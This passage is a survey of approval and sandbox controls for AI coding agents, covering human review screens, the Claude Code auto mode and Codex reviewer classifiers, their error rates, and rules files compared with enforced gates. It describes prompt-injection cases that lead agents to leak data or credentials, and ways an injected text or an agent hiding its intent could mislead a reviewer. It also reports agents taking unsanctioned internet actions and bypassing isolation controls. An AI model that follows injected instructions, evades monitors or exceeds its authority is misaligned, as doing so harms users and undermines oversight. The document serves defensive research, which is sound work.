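A reviewer may need to know more than the details of the next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note causes the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer cannot tell from the request that the file contains data the user said not to send.

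Hossain and colleagues propose four principles for approval screens. The screen should repeat the user's original restriction word for word, show the exact action, state the combined effect of that action and the steps before it, and link every claim to its evidence. A monitor outside the model supplies the facts. It records the agent's calls and tracks which files the agent made from which sources. The screen does not rely on the agent's own account of its work, since a misled agent could give a misleading one.

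Applied to the invoice, and with the choice of refusals that Salerno and colleagues suggest, the screen might contain:

| Part of the screen | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Your request | "Find Acme's March invoice and pay it if it matches the purchase order for £1,840." |
| Proposed action | One transfer of £1,840 to Acme Ltd, account 40118273 |
| Source of the details | Amount from the invoice, account number from the supplier records, with links to both |
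| Check | Invoice total £1,840, purchase order total £1,840, with a link to the order |
| Effect | "This pays the March invoice in full. The records show no earlier payment of it." |
| Recovery | "You may not be able to get this money back." |
| Choices | Pay once, refuse this payment, or refuse all payments to this account |
| No answer | The request expires and no money moves |

The screen should show when evidence is missing, because a reviewer could mistake a blank space for a successful check. If the supplier records are unavailable, for example, it should show that nobody has verified the account number. If the invoice and the records give different numbers, the reviewer needs to see both. The line about recovery follows another suggestion from Salerno and colleagues, whose participants, before allowing an action, often considered whether they could undo it.

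### Approving each action, or setting rules in advance

Users could avoid many of these screens by deciding in advance which kinds of action to allow. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a scripted assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assistant's assigned tasks, such as booking an airport ride. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

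One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

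| Result | Approved every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average permission requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The approval rates are not fully comparable because people who wrote "never" for a category did not receive requests about it, so the requests in the third group went to people who had been less strict. The next row of the table avoids this problem by counting all seven actions for every participant, whether a person or a rule decided. The group with rules still allowed the most overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved everything.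 It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Some participants may have welcomed the extra help. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, as did most people in the other groups. Without that call, the approval rates would be 32.4%, 39.8% and 60.7%, so the call does not explain the gap.

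The rules did little to protect participants because most of the rules postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the time, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, which none of the tasks required, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never".

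The rules also mostly removed requests for harmless actions. Participants with rules each received about seven fewer requests than those who approved everything, but five of those were for harmless actions outside the categories. Fewer requests can improve protection if the remaining ones get more careful attention, or if a rule blocks the overreaching actions. Here, participants still had to decide on an average of 5.7 of the seven overreaching actions, and they approved two-thirds of the ones they saw.

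Fatigue during the session is an unlikely explanation, because the group with the most requests approved the smallest share of overreach. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not collect their reasons. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, which suggests this feeling is a poor guide to how well a design protects them.

The study simulated a day in sessions averaging about 11 minutes, too short to show habits that develop over months, and participants could not lose real money or data. They also could not see the results of their rules and revise them the following week, when they might have written more "allow" and "never" rules. The four categories were broad, so a "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. Across the group, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions.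 Yan assigned people at random at first but later recruited extra participants only for the rules group. The result was similar among the first 94 participants, though only 16 of them had written rules.

### How software practitioners read requests

Salerno and colleagues studied people who deal with real requests at work. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. A third skim them, and about a fifth approve by default. Others look for one detail, such as the file name.

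Three-quarters of the practitioners surveyed check more carefully when an agent requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Over 60% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of the machine. A controller could enforce these refusals without prompting the user each time.

They also judge whether an action fits the task, and 67.3% are less likely to allow one that does not. Human approval is attractive because users know what they intended, but they can only catch a mismatch if the request shows it. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others as well. The edits may all have been within its permissions, so a request that named only the next file would have been easy to approve.

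People pay less attention to approval requests as they see more of them. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and interviewees blamed familiar requests and deadlines. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because a system that learns from inattentive approvals may stop requesting approval for actions the user never considered. The survey relied on volunteers' own reports, and people who approve carelessly may not notice that they do.

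### Approval by habit

The main objection to human approval is that a person who approves everything adds delay without protection. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of requests, according to a report that Salerno and colleagues cite. As with the high acceptance rate on Android, this figure alone does not prove carelessness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports about agents and files, offers more direct evidence of people giving up on review. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the reports, and some users had turned on a mode that allows every action because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. Requests that did not explain their effects played a part in 31, including some of the same reports. For instance, a request to run a setup script may show one short command without showing what the script does.

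The simplest response is to ask the user less often. This reduces interruptions, but Yan's results show that it does not necessarily prevent more overreach. Participants also did not reliably save time overall, because they had to write their rules first. Yan expects the savings to grow over a longer period, since users write the rules only once. More specific rules might also settle more decisions in advance. After a user approves several messages to the same person, the system could suggest a rule for that recipient and still ask about new recipients. The user would have to confirm the rule, which partly addresses Salerno and colleagues' concern about learning from habit.

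The evidence is better for describing requests more fully. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions, and compared four versions of the approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
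| The arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of organising it around the effect is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised screen than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis, and only 20 people used each screen. Even with the best screen, participants approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Organising the information made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, where participants approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two screens.

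Better screens must also show accurate facts. The participants saw correct statements of each action's effect, but in practice a monitor would have to produce them, and in a separate test that monitor detected 89.2% of violations. When Hossain and colleagues used the monitor to block actions directly, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. A controller that recognises a clear violation should probably block it without asking and leave unclear cases to the person.

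Grouping replaces many small decisions with a few larger ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. The coding agent Devin asks once about the plan and again about the finished code. For the invoice, a user reviewing the plan could remove an unnecessary calendar search. The plan could not yet show the account number or whether the totals match, so the payment would still need its own approval.

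Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested how often people should confirm an agent's progress. Checking only at the end is risky in a long task because early mistakes spoil later work. If each step had an independent 5% chance of error, only 21% of 30-step runs would finish without one. Checking every step would find mistakes sooner but take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Zhou and colleagues used a mathematical model to place checkpoints to minimise expected total time. In a study of 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, these checkpoints cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

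This is good evidence that grouping helps people repair errors, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether it stops unwanted actions. Their model assumes that the agent can redo work after a mistake. A checkpoint after a payment might reveal that the money went to the wrong account, but by then it would be too late to stop it. The controller therefore has to hold irreversible actions regardless of where the checkpoints are.

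Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would make careful review more practical. A user who sets a dozen tasks like the invoice in a day, with six calls each, would face 72 requests. People took 33 seconds per request with Hossain and colleagues' best screen. At that rate, reviewing all 72 would take about 40 minutes, and reviewing only the 12 payments would take less than seven. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an option to undo the action afterwards.

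The practitioners tend to check dangerous requests more closely, which gives some reason to think that this would work, but neither Yan nor Salerno and colleagues tested whether people decide better when they see only irreversible actions. Yan's results also suggest that warning people that an action is permanent will not always be enough. Nobody had asked for the old timesheet to be deleted, and the request said that the deletion was permanent, yet 35% of the people who were asked to approve every action allowed it.

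## A second model as the approver

People become less careful as approval requests pile up, but a model can check the hundredth action in a session as closely as the first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the rate at 97%. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, but users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, so they do object to some kinds of request.

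The company reports that 62% of users have at some point either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Without a model reviewer, these users would often have no reviewer at all.

Anthropic also compared human and model reviewers by having a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode, Claude Code's model reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's rate did not change.

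The gap is large, but the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and the company that sells auto mode commissioned the study. People can do better than 13.6%. In Yan's 113-person study, participants who reviewed each action refused about 60% of the overreach. The comparison also used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often either reviewer refuses harmless ones.

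Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of this gap.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, run without review, as do calls that the user's own narrow rules allow. Edits to files inside the project also skip review because developers can inspect them through version control. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that allows every Python command, because the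 most dangerous commands could otherwise skip the classifier.

The classifier is a language model that works in up to two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer on whether to block the call, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it would allow the call, the call runs. Otherwise, it considers the same material again in a second stage and reasons through it before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so Claude Code skips the slower reasoning for them.

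In Anthropic's auto mode, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's other text so that the agent cannot argue for its own actions. It also removes the results of tool calls, where an attacker's instructions are most likely to appear. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to a website and the agent tries to, the classifier receives the attempt, which the user never requested, but not the file's instructions.

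The company tested other combinations. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier perform worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside or weakening security. The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, does not authorise the agent to delete branches from a shared server, because the user may have meant only the local copies.

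Two more checks cover what the classifier might miss. A separate probe scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them. When one agent delegates work to another, the classifier checks the assignment first, because it would appear in the second agent's transcript as a request from the user. The classifier then reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first agent.

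After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the run if it can't. Anthropic later added "hard denies", categories of action, such as sending secrets outside, that the classifier should not approve even if the user requests them. The user can still leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

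Auto mode was optional at first, but Anthropic began making it the default on individual and team plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), in an edition checked against the software in November, lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Scripted sessions and a configuration for health data still start with manual approval.

### Automatic review in Codex

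Codex sends fewer actions to its reviewer because it relies first on a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, anything that can run inside the sandbox does so without review. The reviewer considers requests to cross the sandbox boundary, such as a blocked network connection or an edit outside the permitted folders, and calls to outside tools that already require approval. It answers these requests in place of a person and does not widen the sandbox.

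*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

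The Codex reviewer receives more of the session than auto mode's classifier does. It reads the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results as well as the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make its own read-only checks. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews.

When the reviewer denies an action, the user can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then checks the retry, taking the user's approval into account, and may still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial. This approval is much narrower than approving a tool for the rest of a session.

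### Why the reported error rates differ

Anthropic published its first error rates for auto mode in its original description of the system. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) then tested the system independently. In the table, a miss is an action the reviewer should have blocked but allowed.

| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | 0.4% false denials |
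| Auto mode, real actions beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% misses |
| Auto mode, synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% misses |
| Auto mode, Ji and colleagues, all state-changing actions | 253 | 81.0% misses |
| Auto mode, Ji and colleagues, only actions the classifier reviewed | 160 | 70.3% misses, 31.9% false denials |
| Codex, user-approved requests to leave the sandbox | Number not given | 0.9% false denials |
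| Codex, synthetic actions beyond the user's request | Number not given | 9.7% misses |

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample would not include harmful actions that nobody noticed.

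In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Ji and colleagues focused on uncertain consent by writing 128 requests for work on computer infrastructure in which the goal was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. They compared auto mode's decision on each action with a label for what the user had authorised. They attribute the difference between their figure and Anthropic's 17% to this much harder workload, and do not claim that either figure is wrong.

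The 253 actions include 93 (36.8%) that never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files, which auto mode allows automatically. Agents often made such edits when the command-line tool they expected was unavailable. The miss rate was highest, at 92.9%, in tasks that involved cleaning up old files and resources.

The miss rates apply only to actions that exceeded the user's authority, not to all 253. Working back from the percentages gives 142 such actions, of which auto mode allowed 115. The classifier reviewed and allowed 64 of these, and the other 51 were file edits it never received. Even a perfect classifier would therefore have missed 36% of the unauthorised actions. Reviewing file edits would close that gap but would not help with the 64 actions the classifier got wrong.

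Both sets of figures are for early versions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed. This is good evidence that the classifier improved against deliberate attacks, but Apollo did not repeat the test on ambiguous requests.

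### What the rates mean for 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions for review, and ten exceed its task. At Anthropic's original rates, the reviewer would miss 10 × 0.17 = 1.7 of the ten and wrongly deny 990 × 0.004 = 4.0 of the others. The same calculation for other published rates gives:

| Error rates used | Missed, out of 10 | False denials, out of 990 | Share of denials that are correct |
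|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, both stages (17% and 0.4%) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 68% |
| Auto mode, first stage alone (6.6% and 8.5%) | 0.7 | 84.2 | 10% |
| Codex (9.7% and 0.9%) | 1.0 | 8.9 | 50% |
| Auto mode on ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only (70.3% and 31.9%) | 7.0 | 315.8 | 1% |

The first two rows show why auto mode has a second stage. Reasoning about the flagged calls removes about 80 false denials but adds one miss. The last row is a pessimistic estimate for ordinary work, because few sessions consist entirely of ambiguous requests. For comparison, 8.6 of the ten would get through at the paid testers' refusal rate.

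These calculations also combine the companies' false-denial rates on ordinary work with their miss rates on selected or synthetic cases. The result depends heavily on how common unauthorised actions are. If only one action in 1,000 exceeded the task, auto mode would still make four false denials but catch only 0.8 unauthorised actions on average, so about five in six of its denials would be wrong.

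A false denial often just makes the agent retry, whereas a wrongly approved action may delete a database, so a reviewer can be useful even if most of its denials are mistaken. But frequent denials are not evidence of good protection. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a denial, and takes this as a sign that auto mode is effective. At a false-denial rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 calls, all harmless, would still have about a 10% chance of at least one denial.

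### Text that misleads both models

An injected instruction that misleads the agent may also mislead a reviewer that reads it. Michael and Roesner note that attackers can adapt to model-based guardrails. The Codex reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases in three categories of attack, but Trębacz and colleagues report that they also found ways to mislead it into approving commands in their own tests. They do not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. They also warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

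Auto mode addresses this by keeping tool results from the classifier. This removes the most direct route for an attack, but it also removes evidence. Suppose that, in the invoice task, a message that appears to come from Acme gives a false account number. A reviewer with auto mode's inputs would receive the user's request and the proposed transfer, but neither the message nor the supplier records. Since the user never typed an account number, the reviewer could not tell whether the number came from the records or from an attacker. A reviewer with Codex's inputs could compare the two numbers, but it might also read the attacker's text. Anthropic acknowledges the same problem with job numbers that an agent looks up, and accepts it in order to resist injection.

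Later results on prompt injection are encouraging, but they don't isolate the reviewer's effect. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks turned off, so the agents were already resisting nearly all of these attacks. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03% succeeded, and the drop to 5.83% reflects the sandbox as well as the reviewer. The attacks were also designed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Willison (2026), a software developer who has warned that coding agents are vulnerable, would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result.

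Software can give the reviewer facts that an outsider cannot easily rewrite, so the reviewer can know more without reading everything. Anthropic did this when it added the status of the code repository. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this further with Caper, a system that runs each shell command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace before deciding whether to allow it. Caper records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which connections it attempted. A model reviews this record, and Caper then keeps the changes or restores the workspace.

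Their example is a standard command for clearing old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, and in another it deletes the source code, because each project defines the command differently. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell which files it will delete.

One test used 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, each paired with a version in which the tool is harmless. Under auto mode, with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's classifier, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. Replacing auto mode's review with Caper's, with the same agent and reviewing model, reduced the rate to 6.9%.

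Extra conversation was a poor substitute for evidence of effects. In tests of Caper's own reviewer, which ran outside Claude Code:

| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
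| The command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

The last row suggests that a reviewer with good evidence may need very little of the text that could mislead it. But these tasks suit that approach because no user wanted the hidden damage. When a user might have asked for a deletion, the reviewer also needs to see the request. The tests also ran each task only once and included no attackers who had adapted to Caper. Such an attacker could plant text that ends up in Caper's record, or write a tool that behaves differently when it detects a trial run.

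A controller cannot try a payment and then reverse it, so the invoice task still needs ordinary code to check the account number against the supplier records and refuse a mismatch, whatever the reviewer concludes. Auto mode's hard denies are weaker than this check because they rely on the classifier to recognise that an action belongs to a forbidden category, and MetaPermit's fixed rules also depend on a model's answers. The reviewer still has to judge questions that code cannot settle, such as whether the user's request covers this invoice.

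## Sandboxing in place of permission requests

People and models both approve some actions they should refuse, and every permission request is another chance to make that mistake. A sandbox removes many of these requests by limiting what the agent's commands can reach. If a command can change only one project folder and has no network connection, nobody has to check beforehand whether it is safe, because any damage stays in that folder. The agent needs a decision only when it asks to go beyond the sandbox's limits.

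Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues for sandboxing in place of permission requests by separating how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do. Better training and better reviewers make failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents gain access to more systems. Limiting an agent's access caps that damage, whatever caused the failure.

The post describes an internal test from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with instructions to send credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that compares each action with the user's request would have had little reason to object, since the instruction came from the user, but a block on unknown network addresses would have stopped the transfer.

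### The parts of a coding agent's sandbox

| Part | How it works | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Writable workspace | Commands can change files only in the project folder and a temporary folder | Damage to the user's other files, including settings that affect later sessions |
| Read-only system | Commands can run installed programs but cannot alter them | Tampering with software that other programs rely on |
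| Network allow-list | Traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which refuses any address not on the list | Sending data to an unknown server, or downloading malware from one |
| Unprivileged user | Commands run under an account without administrator rights | Switching off the other limits |

A sandbox's file and network restrictions depend on each other. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), an agent with open network access could send out any private keys it can read, while an agent with unrestricted file access could easily escape the sandbox and then use the network.

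The limits also apply to every program that a command starts. A controller that checks only the text of a command has to predict what the command will do, whereas the operating system enforces a sandbox while the command runs. A sandbox would keep the Caper study's clean-up command out of the user's other folders, but the command could still delete the project's source code, because the agent needs to edit the project. Codex reduces the damage by making the project's version history read-only, so work the user had already committed would survive.

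### Claude Code and Codex

Codex runs its commands in a sandbox by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but it is off until the user or an administrator turns it on.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Where commands can write | The project and temporary folders, except for version history and the agent's own settings | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds |
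| Network access | Off until the user enables it | Open only to approved addresses, with a request the first time a command needs a new one |
| When a command needs more access | Codex asks for approval | The agent may retry the command outside the sandbox, usually after a review by the user or the auto-mode classifier |
| Tools outside the sandbox | Connected apps, which can have their own approval requests | The agent's file and web tools, and most other programs that Claude Code starts |

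In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. The company did not publish a breakdown of the eliminated prompts. In OpenAI's internal snapshot, the sandbox handled about 93% of actions. The first figure measures a reduction in prompts and the second a share of actions, but both suggest that a coding agent can do most of its work inside a sandbox.

An 84% reduction would turn 50 prompts into eight. People who see fewer prompts may stay more attentive, since the paid testers in Anthropic's study refused dangerous commands more often early in a session. But even early on, the testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and neither company's figure measures whether people decide better once a sandbox has removed the routine requests.

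Users of Claude Code's sandbox may also have less protection than they expect. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's file-editing tool follows the ordinary permission rules. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, though an organisation can configure Claude Code not to start in that case. If a user's rule allows a command, the agent can also retry that command outside the sandbox.

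For these reasons, Anthropic does not consider the shell sandbox sufficient for fully unattended work. It recommends running all of Claude Code inside a stronger boundary, such as a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Claude Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine because many of its users could not judge whether a shell command is safe.

### What stricter limits cost

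A tight sandbox can also stop legitimate work. *Permission Denied* measured this by running 12 agents on the 89 tasks in Boundary-Bench at three levels of restriction, with three attempts per task at each level. The strictest level draws on security controls published by NIST, the US standards institute. The success rates below are averages for the 82 tasks that the researchers confirmed were still possible at the strictest level.

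| Level | Restrictions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None: the agent has administrator rights, an open network and a writable system | 72.5% |
| Non-root | No administrator rights | 66.9% |
| NIST-derived high | No administrator rights or way to gain them, a read-only system with a small writable area, and a network list of about 205 domains | 65.1% |

Removing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. The tasks come from Terminal-Bench, which normally lets agents change the machine freely, so the loss may be smaller on work that people already do without administrator rights.

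The restrictions affected agents differently. Over all 89 tasks, the strictest level reduced Grok 4.5's success rate by only 7.1 percentage points but raised its costs by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its costs rose by 21.4%. Excluding the seven tasks that were impossible under the policy, the losses in success rate ranged from 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5.

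Most of the remaining failures came from 32 tasks whose published solution no longer worked, although the researchers found another solution that did. On these tasks, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and the average cost rose to 2.59 times the original. On the 50 tasks whose published solution still worked, the success rate hardly changed and the average cost rose by 14%.

The researchers also read 200 runs of two tasks and found that nearly all the overhead came from workarounds. For example, an agent that could not install a tool in the usual way might build it from source code. The agents were not told about the policy and could not request an exception. A product that identifies the blocked address and lets the user approve it might avoid some of this overhead. Boundary-Bench measures only the overhead from the limits, so it cannot show whether the protection justifies it.

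### Written rules and an enforced gate

An alternative that takes less work is to write the limits in a file that the agent reads. Many teams already keep such a file in their software projects. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared this kind of file with an enforced limit, and published the hypotheses and analysis code before the experiment began.

Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) worked on small software projects with no rules file, with a 278-word rules file on security and coding practice, or with a neutral file of about the same length. All four ran with their usual permission prompts turned off.

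Three of the agents also faced four situations that might lead them to cross a boundary. In one, a service refused a request, but the documentation described an older route marked "do not use". The others involved a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction and an unnecessary software package. For these tests, the rules file included an extra rule about the relevant boundary. For the first three, Dhuri also built a gate, which is ordinary code that sits between the agent and a simulated service and blocks forbidden requests.

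Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked them all. In 45 runs with the neutral file and no gate, requests of the same kind reached the simulated service seven times, though the service refused three of them.

The experiment cannot show whether the rules file prevented any crossings. Because of a mistake in Dhuri's script, the gate was active in every run that compared the rules file with no file, except in the package test. Each condition also had only 15 runs per boundary, too few to draw a conclusion under the published analysis plan. The gate's perfect record is unsurprising, since Dhuri knew which requests it had to block.

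The rules may have affected behaviour. Without the rules file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five relevant runs. With the file, no found token reached the service in five runs, although the gate blocked one attempt. With so few runs, the result only justifies testing the effect again.

The rules also unintentionally changed ordinary work. Under one rule, agents had to require a unique key for any request that someone might retry. This makes sense for payments, where the key lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. Codex also applied the rule to parts of the projects where the task had not asked for it, and its average score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The effect of a written rule therefore depends on how each agent interprets it, while a gate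 blocks the same requests from every agent. Dhuri notes that a gate works only for boundaries that someone can specify in advance.

### Unwanted actions through allowed services

A network limit works well when the task doesn't need the blocked service. In the invoice task, however, the agent must reach the payment service. Once that address is on the allow-list, a sandbox would allow a payment of £18,400 to a stranger as well as one of £1,840 to Acme. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the name of the destination and does not inspect encrypted traffic. Even if it could read the amount and the payee, it would need the user's grant to check them against.

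Anthropic encountered this problem in Claude Cowork. Its allow-list included Anthropic's servers, which the product has to connect to. An outside researcher reported that an instruction hidden in a file could make the agent send the user's files to another person's account on those servers. The sandbox had worked as designed. Anthropic now describes an allow-list entry as a "capability grant", because it makes everything the service can do available to the agent. The company fixed the fault by adding a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the current session's credential.

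Agents can also misuse an allowed connection when nobody has planted an instruction. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of these runs, including an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public open-source project.

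The agents' internet access already allowed more than the challenge authorised, so they did not have to escape the sandbox. Bhushan calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent gets past the sandbox's limits. OpenAI reported a containment failure in August 2026, after its agents bypassed isolation controls during an evaluation and reached other companies' systems.

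About 8% of the institute's runs included an unsanctioned action. That figure is a poor guide to how often agents would do this in ordinary office work, because a cybersecurity challenge encourages them to look for weaknesses and Bhushan's account is second-hand. The runs are better evidence for the narrower claim that an agent can exceed its task even when every technical limit holds.

A sandbox also doesn't separate the user's instructions from other text inside the boundary. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default* that a sandbox narrows the agent's authority at the boundary but adds no second level of privilege inside it. If Acme's invoice misleads the agent, the agent can still do everything the sandbox allows.

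### Remaining decisions and credentials

A sandbox can remove the need to approve most of a coding agent's work inside a project, such as editing source code, running tests and compiling programs. It can also enforce rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on changing system files. The user still needs version control or a backup, because the agent can damage the project itself.

A controller still has to decide when the agent may cross the sandbox boundary and what it may do with the services outside. Many boundary decisions can be written as rules in advance. For example, OpenAI allows its own Codex agents to reach expected addresses, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Actions through an allowed service need rules about their arguments, like Progent's rule for the payee and amount, or resource permissions like AC4A's. Those that are hard to reverse also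 need approval.

The sandbox does little to narrow these decisions if the agent can read a powerful credential. According to Anthropic's guide to the Bash tool, commands in Claude Code's sandbox could by default read most files on the computer, including common credential files. The user has to block those files separately. Anthropic's current documentation describes a setting that does this and can also remove credentials from the environment variables that commands inherit.

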